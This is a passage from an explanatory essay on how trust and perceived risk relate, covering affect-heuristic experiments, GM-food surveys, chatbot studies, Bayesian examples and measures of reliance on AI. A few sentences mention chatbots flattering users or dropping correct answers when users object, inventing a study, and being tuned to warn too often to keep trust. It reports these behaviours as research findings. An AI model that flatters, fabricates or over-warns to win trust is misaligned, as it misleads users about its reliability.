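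A less emotional explanation is that people may think carefully about both risks and benefits, then report their overall verdict whichever they are asked about. To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. Half of the students had about five seconds for each rating, which left little time for careful thought. If the inverse relationship came from deliberation, time pressure should have weakened it, but the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. With so few students, that difference was only marginally statistically significant.

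Their other experiment tried to change the feeling directly. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read short texts about only the risks or only the benefits and rated everything again. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power explained that it does not use up fossil fuels and can supply almost unlimited electricity, but did not mention accidents or waste. Students who judged risks and benefits separately would have had no reason to change their risk ratings after reading it. On average, though, students who read about high benefits lowered their risk ratings for all three technologies.

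The effect also worked in the other direction. A reassuring text about the safety of nuclear power reduced its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual students were less predictable than these averages suggest. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%.

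Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high benefits lowered perceived risk by an average of 0.62 points on the ten-point scale. Warnings about risk lowered perceived benefit by 1.01 points, and reassurance about risk raised perceived benefit by 0.74. Texts about low benefits made the technologies seem less useful but not riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefits may arouse little feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

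The replication leaves little doubt that information about benefits can change judgements of risk. It is less clear that feelings cause this change, and Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor Finucane's group showed that they do. Readers may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Some may also have lowered their risk ratings through reasoning. The text on the benefits of nuclear power included avoiding dependence on imported oil, which a reader could reasonably think makes the country safer.

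The experiments also did not measure trust, so applying the affect heuristic to trust requires a further inference. The reassuring text about nuclear power, for example, described a good accident record, but it also told readers that the federal government monitors the industry heavily and keeps regulators at every plant. Students who then saw less risk may have been responding to the record, to their trust in the regulators, or to a generally better feeling about nuclear power.

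### Trust and genetically modified food

The most direct attempts to extend the attitude-first explanation to trust concerned food. In *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002) questioned the assumption that trust makes people accept a food technology by lowering the risk they see in it. They thought trust and perceived risk could both express a more general attitude.

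Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, used three sets of British data on genetically modified food to compare the causal chain account, in which trust shapes attitudes, with the associationist view, in which attitudes shape trust. Their results favoured the associationist view, because trust in regulators looked more like a sign that someone already found the food acceptable than a reason for finding it acceptable. Affect also accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common.

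Survey data can help test whether trust and perceived risk are correlated only because both are related to a more general attitude. Suppose people's general attitude to genetically modified food has a correlation of 0.7 with trust in its regulators and −0.6 with perceived risk. If attitude is the only thing connecting trust with perceived risk, their correlation will be 0.7 × −0.6, or −0.42, and it will be zero among people with the same attitude. A researcher can therefore hold attitude constant statistically and see how much of the correlation is left.

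The weakness of this test is that people's answers about whether modified food is acceptable might be a result of perceived risk rather than a cause of it. Suppose trust lowers perceived risk, with a correlation of −0.6, and lower perceived risk then makes the food more acceptable, with a correlation of −0.7 between risk and acceptability. Holding acceptability constant would still shrink the correlation between trust and perceived risk from −0.60 to about −0.47, even though trust was what lowered perceived risk. We should therefore expect some shrinkage under either explanation. Only a large drop favours the attitude-first explanation, and even that could arise if the acceptability question measured perceived risk better than the risk question did.

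An experiment avoids part of this problem because researchers can choose which source each participant hears from. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, gave people information about genetically modified beer or yoghurt and attributed it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. If trust drives perceived risk, sources that people trusted should have swayed them more. But participants' opinions of the source contributed very little to changes in their attitudes.

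That result is only weak evidence against the trust-first explanation. The information had little effect on people's attitudes whoever it came from, so there was little change for trust to strengthen or weaken. Europeans were also arguing bitterly about genetically modified food at the time, and many participants must have already made up their minds. Trust may have more influence when people first encounter a technology and have no settled opinion about it.

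### Does trust stand in for knowledge?

If people use trust as a substitute for knowledge, it should influence them most when they know little about a hazard. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested this prediction with about 90 American students, who rated 25 hazards for risk, benefit, their own knowledge and their trust in the authorities responsible. Higher trust went with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit for hazards the students felt they knew little about, but made no apparent difference for hazards they felt well informed about.

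For two decades this was a leading argument for the trust-first explanation. It fits the idea that people who can't judge a danger themselves rely on their opinion of the experts. It doesn't exclude the attitude-first explanation, since people who know little about a subject may also depend more on their feelings about it. But it offered a plausible explanation of when trust should matter and why it should matter so much for technologies that few people understand.

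*Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge, Control, and Time?* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) reports a later and much larger repeat of the study. In 2022 the researchers asked 1,070 people, mostly American online workers and students in Germany and the Netherlands, about 33 hazards, including all 25 of the original ones, and collected 35,310 ratings of risk. They had preregistered the main test, recording in advance how they would carry it out.

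Trust again predicted lower perceived risk, with a standardised coefficient of −0.16. When trust was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely ratings vary), perceived risk was 0.16 standard deviations lower, or roughly 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. The strength of the link varied considerably between hazards.

The effect of knowledge was in the opposite direction. The coefficient for trust was −0.15 among people who felt they knew relatively little about a hazard and −0.18 among those who felt they knew a lot, but this difference is too small to support a new theory. More importantly, trust was still clearly connected with perceived risk among people who felt knowledgeable, where the original study had found no connection. Pauer and colleagues found the same when they used only the original 25 hazards and when they copied the original method of analysis.

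They suggest that the earlier result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that access to information may have changed the relationship since then. In 2000, people who wanted to know about pesticides had few alternatives to trusting the authorities, but now they can look the subject up online and feel well informed, rightly or wrongly. The data can't show which explanation is right. A third possibility, which fits the attitude-first explanation, is that people who feel well informed about a hazard have firmer opinions about everything connected with it, including its regulators.

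Pauer and colleagues also asked people how much control they felt they had over a hazard, from much less than they would like to much more. Trust predicted perceived risk slightly more strongly among people who wanted more control (a coefficient of −0.13, compared with −0.10). The difference was larger for hazards that people often encountered (−0.27 compared with −0.20) and absent for hazards that they rarely encountered. Pauer and colleagues suggest that people who cannot manage a threat themselves judge it by their confidence in the powerful people who can.

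This analysis was exploratory. The registered plan mentioned control only vaguely, and the researchers say the result should not be treated as confirmed. The wording of the question raises a further doubt, because saying that you have much less control than you would like is also a complaint. Resentment of a hazard might lead people to complain about their lack of control, distrust the authorities and rate the risk as high. Still, the idea is worth testing on AI, which was not among the 33 hazards. If it is correct, trust in an insurer should affect the fears of a customer scored by the insurer's system without her consent more than trust in a chatbot affects the fears of a user who can close the window.

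Pauer and colleagues also point out that trust does not always go with lower perceived risk. People who trust an authority that warns them about something tend to worry more, as with climate change. Under the trust-first explanation, then, trust should lower perceived risk when the trusted party is managing the danger or says that it is small, and raise it when that party gives a warning.

### Opposite arrows in research on AI

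Two groups of researchers published studies of AI in early 2026 that assume opposite answers. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) proposes a model in which people trust a chatbot more when it seems more human, and that trust then changes how risky its advice seems.

The researchers had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight versions of the chatbot, which varied in picture (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), name ("David" or a code) and writing style (friendly or machine-like). Afterwards, participants rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. Like Su, the researchers measured cognitive trust (in the chatbot's competence) and affective trust (in its care) separately.

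People who found the chatbot more humanlike reported more trust of both kinds, and people with more cognitive trust saw less risk in the investment. Reani, He and Bao conclude that a humanlike chatbot reduces perceived risk by increasing trust.

The version of the chatbot that people were randomly assigned had a small effect on how human they found it, accounting for 1.6% of the variation in their ratings, and no detectable effect on either kind of trust. Random assignment therefore doesn't support the links from seeming human to trust and from trust to perceived risk, which come from comparing different people's answers, as in a survey. Someone who is fond of chatbots may rate one as more human and more competent whichever version she meets. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their results suggest, but do not prove, that trust itself reduces perceived risk.

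The links were also weak, with a correlation of only −0.12 between cognitive trust and perceived risk. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human thought the investment slightly riskier, because the reduction in perceived risk that went with cognitive trust was smaller than other associations in the opposite direction. Based on these results, a company could not count on calming its customers by making its financial chatbot more human.

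One result fits poorly with the attitude-first explanation. If a general good feeling produced all of these answers, affective trust should have correlated with lower perceived risk, since it is the measure closest to simple liking. Instead, its correlation with perceived risk was slightly positive, at 0.08. This may be because the question was about an investment, and people can like an adviser and still fear the stock market.

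Knowledge seemed to matter too. The path from seeming human, through cognitive trust, to lower perceived risk was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance. This resembles what Siegrist and Cvetkovich found, but in the investment study knowledge weakened a different link, the one between seeming human and winning trust. The study's model assumed that the link between trust and perceived risk was the same at every level of knowledge, so the study could not test their idea.

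Babiker, Basel Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Do emotions matter in AI?*, use a model in which people who see a greater risk in an AI system feel worse about it, and these feelings then reduce their trust. They showed 639 people in Britain and the Arab Gulf states four scenarios, in which an AI system had low or high automation and was used for a task of low or high criticality, meaning how much depended on the task. For each scenario, participants rated the risk, their emotional response and their trust.

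People who saw more risk reported less trust and less positive feelings. These links were weakest when automation and criticality were both low, and grew stronger as criticality increased. Emotional response statistically accounted for all of the link between perceived risk and trust among British participants in the scenario with low automation and low criticality, and for part of it in every other case.

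Babiker and colleagues assigned the scenarios, but people reported their feelings, trust and perceived risk in the same sitting, so the order in the model is an assumption. According to the affect heuristic, the judgement of risk would follow from the feeling. The study's correlations don't rule out that order, even though both the study and the experiments on nuclear power give emotion an important role.

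### Why correlations fit all three explanations

In the review *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concludes that most research on trust and risk consists of surveys, which provide limited information about causes. He calls for more experiments on whether trust results from people's attitudes to a technology or influences them. His advice carries some weight because his own work helped make trust prominent in the field.

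The problem does not go away when researchers measure a third variable such as emotion. Suppose that perceived risk has a correlation of −0.6 with positive feeling about an AI system, and that positive feeling has a correlation of 0.7 with trust. Consider three ways in which these could be connected:

- perceived risk changes the feeling, and the feeling changes trust;
- trust changes the feeling, and the feeling changes perceived risk;
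- the feeling comes first and changes both.

In all three arrangements, the correlation between trust and perceived risk will be −0.6 × 0.7, or −0.42, and it will disappear among people who have the same feeling. Researchers describe this disappearance by saying that emotion "fully mediates" the link, and they would find it whichever of the three arrangements is correct. When emotion accounts for only part of the link, a researcher can add a direct arrow between trust and perceived risk to any of the three, and each will then fit the data perfectly.

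A larger sample would measure the −0.42 correlation more precisely, but it would not show whether trust affects perceived risk or the reverse. Correlations can still rule out some causal explanations. For instance, if trust and perceived risk each affected people's feelings but had no other connection, they would not correlate with each other.

Measuring trust before the event that people later judge helps somewhat. Pauer and colleagues cite a study in which trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. Reactions to the accident cannot have caused trust that people had already reported. But a long-standing dislike of nuclear power could have made people both distrust its managers before the accident and feel more alarmed after it, without the distrust causing the alarm.

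### What an experiment has to change

Experiments can separate the explanations because a researcher can change one thing and see what changes as a result. Taken alone, each explanation predicts the following.

| What the researchers do | If trust comes first | If attitude comes first | If perceived risk comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise trust and nothing else | Perceived risk falls | Perceived risk stays the same | Perceived risk stays the same |
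| Make people like the technology more | Neither changes | Trust rises and perceived risk falls | Neither changes |
| Lower perceived risk and nothing else | Trust stays the same | Trust stays the same | Trust rises |

Finucane and colleagues came close to the second row with their benefit texts, but they didn't ask about trust, so they tested only half of its prediction. Repeating the experiment with a question about trust in the companies that run the technology would be cheap. If praising the usefulness of nuclear power made people trust its operators more as well as fear it less, the attitude-first explanation would have much better support than surveys can give it.

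It is hard to change trust and nothing else. The sycophancy experiments showed that users trust a chatbot more when it approves of them, but they probably also like it more. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) examines automated driving with and without errors. A passenger who sees the car make an error has a reason to trust it less and a separate reason to think the journey dangerous, so the two ratings could both change without either affecting the other. An experiment also has to succeed in changing trust, which the names and photographs in the investment study did not do.

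One solution is to vary both an AI system's verdict and how much people trust the system. Suppose participants read about a patient with a mole that has a 20% chance of being malignant. An AI system classifies the mole from a photograph. Half of the participants learn that the system correctly classifies 95% of malignant moles and 95% of harmless ones, and the other half learn that it correctly classifies 70% of each. Within each group, half learn that the system classified this mole as harmless, and half learn that it classified the mole as malignant.

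A participant who reasons correctly will move her estimate further towards the system's verdict when the system has the better record. If the system called the mole harmless, the chance that it is malignant falls to about 1% with the better record and about 10% with the worse one. If the system called it malignant, the chance rises to about 83% with the better record and about 37% with the worse one. So if trust works as a judgement of reliability, more trust should lower perceived risk after reassurance and raise it after a warning.

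If trust works as a warm feeling instead, people who like the more accurate system should feel better about the whole situation and so worry less in both cases, even when the system has just told them that the mole is malignant. Most surveys cannot distinguish these two kinds of influence because they cover hazards whose managers say that everything is under control, so both kinds lower perceived risk.

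To test the risk-first explanation, researchers would have to change the danger without giving participants evidence about the system's reliability. They could tell half of the participants that the disease they are asking a chatbot about is more often fatal than doctors used to think. This gives those participants no reason to think the chatbot is less reliable, whereas telling them that it often makes mistakes would. If the participants still trusted it less, perceived risk would be lowering their trust. If they trusted it as much as before but decided to see a doctor, only their standard for relying on it would have changed, as it should under Coleman's rule when more is at stake.

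Researchers need to word their questions as carefully as they design the study. Asking "How risky would it be to follow this advice?" is close to asking whether someone trusts the advice, so a correlation between answers about risk and trust may partly reflect the wording. It would be safer to ask how likely the patient is to be ill and, separately, how likely the system is to be wrong.

Even a well-designed experiment of this sort would last less than an hour for each participant, whereas attitudes to a technology can take years to form. Trust that had no effect on perceived risk in the laboratory might still affect it slowly, for instance by influencing which reports of accidents people believe. To detect that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to conditions that change their trust, then question them again over months of ordinary use.

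## How does trust or distrust change the way later evidence of risk is read?

Suppose a hospital announces that its diagnostic software missed four tumours last year and that engineers have since fixed the fault. A patient who trusts the hospital may be glad that it admits its mistakes, while one who distrusts it may wonder how many other tumours the software missed. Trust can produce such different reactions by changing how people interpret evidence, how much of it they come across, and whose reports they believe.

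### Reading the same evidence differently

Keren's *Trust and Belief* retells a case from the philosopher Judith Baker's "Trust and Rationality" (1987), in which someone accuses your friend of embezzling money she distributes to the needy. If you really trust her, you will tend to disbelieve the accusation without weighing the evidence for her honesty against the evidence of theft. Well-supported beliefs also resist contrary evidence, but here you may have no particular evidence that the accusation is false. Baker suggested that we reconsider what makes a belief rational, rather than conclude that such trust is irrational.

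On one proposal, trust can be rational because of what it achieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient in an emergency room who stays calm by trusting the doctors. But on Hieronymi's argument, such benefits are not evidence that the doctors are competent.

Keren thinks that trusting someone involves lowering one's guard, and that trusting people see reason to drop some precautions, including weighing evidence against the person they trust. Some resistance to evidence is then part of trust, and is reasonable as long as good evidence supported the trust to begin with. This explanation is more convincing when the new evidence is a vague rumour than when it is a bank statement that shows the money going into your friend's account. It also gives little support to someone who has asked a chatbot fifty questions and never checked an answer, because she knows far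 less about its record than you know about your friend's character.

Feelings can produce the same resistance without good grounds. Jones (2018), in *Trust Distrust and Affective Looping*, argues that trust and distrust tend to confirm themselves because they are partly emotional. A person's feeling about someone changes how she interprets their actions and motives, and the interpretation then seems to justify the feeling. Jones calls this affective looping. Fear and contempt drive out trust, and compassion drives out distrust. Someone who fears an AI company may read its safety warnings as admissions of danger, become more afraid, and read the next warning even more negatively. The loop is hard for her to notice because at each step she seems to have a reason for her distrust.

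Someone who distrusts an AI company can reasonably treat either a warning from the company or its silence as evidence of danger, but not both. If a warning should raise their estimate of the risk, the absence of one should lower it at least slightly. If they would have become more suspicious either way, they have learned nothing about the risk from what the company did, although it will feel like confirmation.

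Jones also thinks that trust and distrust spread to new matters once they take hold. D'Cruz reports her earlier work on "spillover", in which distrust of one person extends to others who resemble them. Jones's example of how distrust distorts evidence is how often American police stop young black men, who seem to signal untrustworthiness "by doing nothing at all". There is some experimental evidence of spillover from milder cases. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a study in which people read about a doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe. They lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally.

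But distrust can also spread for good reasons. D'Cruz points out that you may distrust someone to rewire your house because he offered to do it without recognising that the job was beyond him. You then have grounds to doubt his plumbing too, since he may not tell you when that is beyond him either. Similarly, a chatbot that invents a medical study gives its user reason to doubt its legal answers if it gave no sign that the study was a guess. It would be a mistake to extend the same doubt to a different product that handles uncertainty better.

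### Seeing only some of the evidence

Trust or distrust in a system can persist even when people don't misread any evidence. People who distrust a system often stop using it, so they never find out whether they were wrong, while those who trust it keep using it but stop checking it, so they miss many of its failures.

Suppose 1,000 people try a system that answers correctly nine times out of ten, and each checks the first two answers. About 100 find the first answer wrong and give up, and another 90 give up when the second is wrong. These 190 people have seen the system succeed at most half the time, and they will never see the later correct answers that would change their minds. The other 810 have seen two correct answers, so they stop checking and notice only the errors that come to light by themselves. If one error in five does, each of these people will receive about ten wrong answers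 in the next hundred and notice two. The system is 90% accurate, but it will seem 98% accurate to them and at most 50% accurate to those who gave up.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser before answering questions. When they learned the correct answers afterwards, they adjusted their reliance to how helpful the adviser had been, but without this feedback, they found an adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right. The study suggests that this happens when people lack both feedback and a confident understanding of the subject, as most patients do when they ask a chatbot about a blood test.

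Mistaken distrust is easier to correct than mistaken trust. A person who has given up on a system can try it again when little is at stake, or ask people who still use it, but a person who trusts it has no obvious reason to do anything differently. Checking a few randomly chosen answers would help her, if she can do it. Ten checks would give her about a 65% chance of finding at least one error in the system described above, and choosing at random would not exclude errors she would otherwise overlook.

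### Deciding whom to believe

People who lack first-hand evidence have to rely on reports, and they judge a report's source partly by whether they find the report plausible. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, shows that this can be correct reasoning, though it can also look like prejudice.

Amy thinks there is an 80% chance that a new medical chatbot is safe, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. A critic they don't know tests the chatbot and reports that it is dangerous. Amy and Ben both give the critic a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable critic is right 95% of the time, and an unreliable one says "dangerous" half the time, whether or not the chatbot is dangerous.

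The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 imagined cases that match each person's beliefs. In Amy's 1,000 cases, the chatbot is safe in 800, and the critic is reliable in 400 of those. A reliable critic wrongly calls a safe chatbot dangerous 5% of the time, which makes 20 cases. The other figures follow the same way.

| Chatbot and critic | Reports of danger in Amy's 1,000 cases | Reports of danger in Ben's 1,000 cases |
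|---|---|---|
| Safe chatbot, reliable critic | 20 | 5 |
| Safe chatbot, unreliable critic | 200 | 50 |
| Dangerous chatbot, reliable critic | 95 | 380 |
| Dangerous chatbot, unreliable critic | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 365 | 635 |

The critic did report danger, so only these cases matter now. The chatbot is safe in 220 of Amy's 365 cases, so she should now think there is a 60% chance that it is safe. The critic is reliable in 115 of them, so her trust in the critic should fall from 50% to 32%. Ben should now think there is a 9% chance that the chatbot is safe (55 of 635) and a 61% chance that the critic is reliable (385 of 635).

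The report makes Amy less confident in the chatbot, and it affects her judgement as much as Ben's, dividing the odds of safety by about 2.6 for both of them. They now disagree about how reliable the critic is. A report of danger surprises Amy, and surprising reports come more often from people who are guessing, while Ben would expect a good critic to report danger.

Suppose the critic runs a completely fresh test and again reports danger. The table shows what each of them should believe after one, two and five such reports.

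| Reports of danger | Amy: chatbot is safe | Amy: critic is reliable | Ben: chatbot is safe | Ben: critic is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| One | 60% | 32% | 9% | 61% |
| Two | 47% | 42% | 5% | 74% |
| Five | 13% | 83% | 1% | 95% |

Amy's trust in the critic recovers with the second report. An unreliable critic would say "dangerous" twice in a row only a quarter of the time, so the repeated answer is evidence that the critic is reliable. By the fifth report, she and Ben largely agree about both the chatbot and the critic.

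A second critic would persuade Amy faster. If someone else, whom she also gives a 50% chance of being reliable, reports danger after the first critic's first report, she should put the chance that the chatbot is safe at 37% instead of 47%. She should also raise her estimate of the first critic's reliability from 32% to 45%. These changes are justified only if the second critic tested the chatbot independently. Critics who repeat each other are like two doctors Keren describes, who each accept a diagnosis only because the other does, so neither belief has support.

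The disagreement can also spread, as Jones says distrust does, even though the example involves no feelings. Suppose that, after the first report, the critic says a second, unrelated chatbot is dangerous. Amy and Ben had both given this chatbot a 50% chance of being safe. Amy should now put the chance at 36% and Ben at 23%. They now disagree about the second chatbot only because they have come to different views of the critic.

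Whether such divergence is rational depends first on where Amy's 80% and Ben's 20% came from. If Amy got hers from the chatbot's friendly manner, the arithmetic is still valid, but her conclusion is no better than her starting point. She also has to use each report only once. If she marks the critic down to 32% because of the report and then uses the 32% to reconsider the same report, she ends up 69% confident that the chatbot is safe instead of 60%. The same mistake would leave Ben at 7% instead of 9%. It is easy to miss, since "she would say that" feels like a new reason to ignore what someone has said. Amy and Ben must also not be certain about the critic in advance. If Amy had been sure that the critic was unreliable, no number of reports would have changed her mind.

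Surveys show that prior trust affects how people take in news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) examined attitudes to the nuclear power and food supply industries, and found that both the kind of news and people's existing trust mattered. According to Eiser and White, good news about the managers of nuclear plants increased trust more among people who already trusted them, while people with little trust found bad news more informative. These findings fit affective looping as well as they fit the calculation for Amy and Ben. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure people's starting beliefs precisely enough to work out how far the news should have shifted them.

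### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Many psychologists think that people give bad reports more weight than good ones, whereas Amy and Ben weighted them equally. Slovic wrote in 1993 that trust usually takes a long time to build but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He and his colleagues showed people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant and asked how each would change their trust. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, according to Eiser and White's reanalysis.

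This asymmetry could be reasonable. Suppose that a well-run plant falsifies 1% of its records and a badly run one falsifies 20%. An inspector thinks a plant is equally likely to be either kind, and she picks one of its records at random. If the record is genuine, the chance that the plant is well run rises only to 55%, because even badly run plants keep mostly genuine records. If it is falsified, the chance falls to about 5%, and she would have to read about 14 genuine records to get back to 50%.

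The same reasoning can give good news more weight than bad. Suppose a good diagnostic program finds a certain rare tumour half the time and a bad one finds it 2% of the time. If a program is equally likely to be good or bad, a single success raises the chance that it is good to 96%, but a single failure lowers it only to 34%. So whether trust ought to be easier to lose than to gain depends on how often good and bad performers succeed.

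White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, suspected that bad news had such a large effect on trust in Slovic's study partly because people already disliked nuclear power. They wrote descriptions of six good and six bad events and told people that these had happened in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news affected trust more than good news did for the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively.

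A new study of nuclear plants also separated specific events, such as an accident, from general policies, such as careful training of staff. On a scale from −3 to +3, bad events changed trust by 1.55 points and good events by 0.83. Good and bad policies had almost identical effects (1.69 and 1.68). People learn more from a policy than from one uneventful day because a policy covers many occasions.

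The kind of mistake also affects trust. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, compared four outcomes: correctly detecting a danger, correctly finding none, missing a real danger, and raising a false alarm. In each case the managers were either open about what had happened or not. People trusted managers more if they were cautious and open, while being correct made much less difference. Trust rose when managers shut down a nuclear plant and warned local residents because of an alarm that proved faulty. It fell steeply only when they missed a danger and concealed it.

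These were reactions to single events, and Eiser and White expect people to lose patience after several false alarms in a row. If the result holds for AI, a health chatbot that needlessly sends a user to a doctor may keep her trust, while one that wrongly reassures her will lose it if she finds out. That would give developers who want to keep users' trust a reason to make their chatbots warn too often. Some extra caution is sensible when a missed illness is much worse than a wasted appointment, but the trust gained from it would not show that the chatbot can tell who needs a doctor.

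Slovic's claim also has support outside nuclear power. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found that 393 student nurses lost more trust in risk management after a failure to communicate openly about dangers at work than they gained after open communication.

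All of these people were responding to descriptions of events and predicting or reporting their own trust at the time. Studies that follow the public through real events suggest that trust can be more durable. Eiser and colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and again afterwards. Opposition increased only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

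Trust can also recover quickly. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, found that British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999. During those years, the government linked a fatal brain disease to infected beef, and a scientist said on television that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats. By 2002 confidence had risen to 50%, even though farmers discovered in 2000 that they had unknowingly planted unapproved modified seed. This recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that lost trust takes very long to return. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that one piece of bad news outweighs one piece of good news, because press coverage became more favourable after 1999 and people may have heard more good news.

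Slovic's claim therefore seems right about many specific failures, especially hidden ones in industries people already dislike, but too strong as a general law.

### Trust after an AI system makes a mistake

People do not always treat a chatbot's error as a reason for distrust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) classified people's responses to three kinds of error. When a chatbot had made something up, about 18% of responses expressed distrust and 20% made future trust depend on how it performed. For ordinary factual errors, the figures were 9% and 12%. Biased answers provoked less reaction, and 40% of the responses to them described the error as minor. These figures cover only what people chose to mention, so some who didn't mention distrust may still have felt it.

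Who corrects an AI's mistake seems to affect how much people trust it afterwards. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew made a factual error, and then either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected it. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about the fact equally well, but only Drew's own correction left its credibility undamaged. The study's explanation is that an outside correction shows Drew was wrong but doesn't show it has improved. People who felt a social connection with Drew also responded more strongly to its correction, but not to the other two.

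Trusting a chatbot more after it corrects itself is similar to forgiving a manager who admits a mistake, which people have been found to do. It is partly reasonable, because a system that catches some of its errors is better than one that catches none. But a single correction is weak evidence of how many errors remain, and users might trust a chatbot more for correcting trivial errors while it leaves serious ones uncorrected. A sycophantic chatbot may also withdraw a correct answer when a user objects, which would look like the same honesty.

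Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures, at least in research on robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot kept making mistakes and tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations, none of which fully restored trust. Trust may not have had time to recover between mistakes, and people would have been wrong to keep trusting a robot that kept failing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews further evidence that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate. Breaking a promise to do better reduces trust more sharply than failing after a simpler attempt at repair, and denying responsibility can be worse than attempting no repair.

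Almost all of this evidence concerns failures that people know about. In the experiments with consistently wrong advisers, the advisers kept their influence without apologising when people never learned the correct answers. For lay users of chatbots, continuing to trust a system because they haven't noticed its errors may be a bigger problem than losing trust after an error they do notice.

People may keep relying on a system even after they learn about an error. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: people's stated opinion of the system may not change, it may change in the right direction but too little, or it may change while they continue to rely on the system as before. More evidence might help with the second problem, but in the third case people may need help acting on their new opinion, such as a clear rule about which answers to check.

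## How closely does people's trust in AI follow its accuracy?

People who rely well on an AI system accept its answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. Asking people how much they trust the system is a poor way to measure this. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who said they trusted the AI system more were also more likely to follow its advice, but the correlation was only 0.425, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Many researchers now record what people do with each answer, but this can also mislead if they count the wrong things.

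### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Suppose an AI system labels 100 insurance claims as honest or fraudulent and gets 80 right. A clerk then accepts or rejects each label.

| | Clerk accepts the label | Clerk rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| System is right (80 claims) | 76 | 4 (underreliance) |
| System is wrong (20 claims) | 4 (overreliance) | 16 |

She rejects 5% of the correct labels and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Since there are only two possible labels, she gets the right answer whenever she rejects a wrong one, so she gets 92 claims right in total.

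A second clerk doesn't read the claims and accepts four labels in five at random. On average he accepts 64 of the 80 right labels and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Both clerks accept 80 labels, so a researcher who recorded only how often they agreed with the system would give them the same score. That score would look ideal, because it matches the system's 80% accuracy. But the second clerk gets only 68 claims right on average, fewer than the 80 he would have got by accepting every label.

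*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure reliance properly. Eight of them reported how often people agreed with the system, usually alongside better measures. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also describes underreliance as understudied, although it can do as much harm as overreliance.

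The table doesn't show what the clerk would have decided alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the system's. Suppose the first clerk did this, and her answers matched 60 of the system's 80 right labels. On the other 20, she switched to the system's answer 16 times. Max Schemmer and colleagues call this share, 80% in her case, relative AI reliance. Suppose she also started with the right answer on 16 of the 20 claims that the system got wrong. She kept all 16 answers, so her relative self-reliance is 100%. She had already made the same mistake on the four claims where she accepted a wrong label, so the system failed to correct those errors but did not cause them.

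These measures need a known right answer for every case, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a clinic. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Raees and Papangelis warn that results from such tasks may not carry over to people doing their own jobs.

### Would trust change if the system did?

A person's trust can match a system's accuracy by accident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls trust warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to do what the user trusts it to do. For example, a company with a large budget may build a system that is both accurate and attractive. If a user trusts the system because of its appearance, her trust is unwarranted even though the system is accurate, because she would trust it just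 as much if its answers got worse.

This suggests a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system itself better or worse, for instance by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

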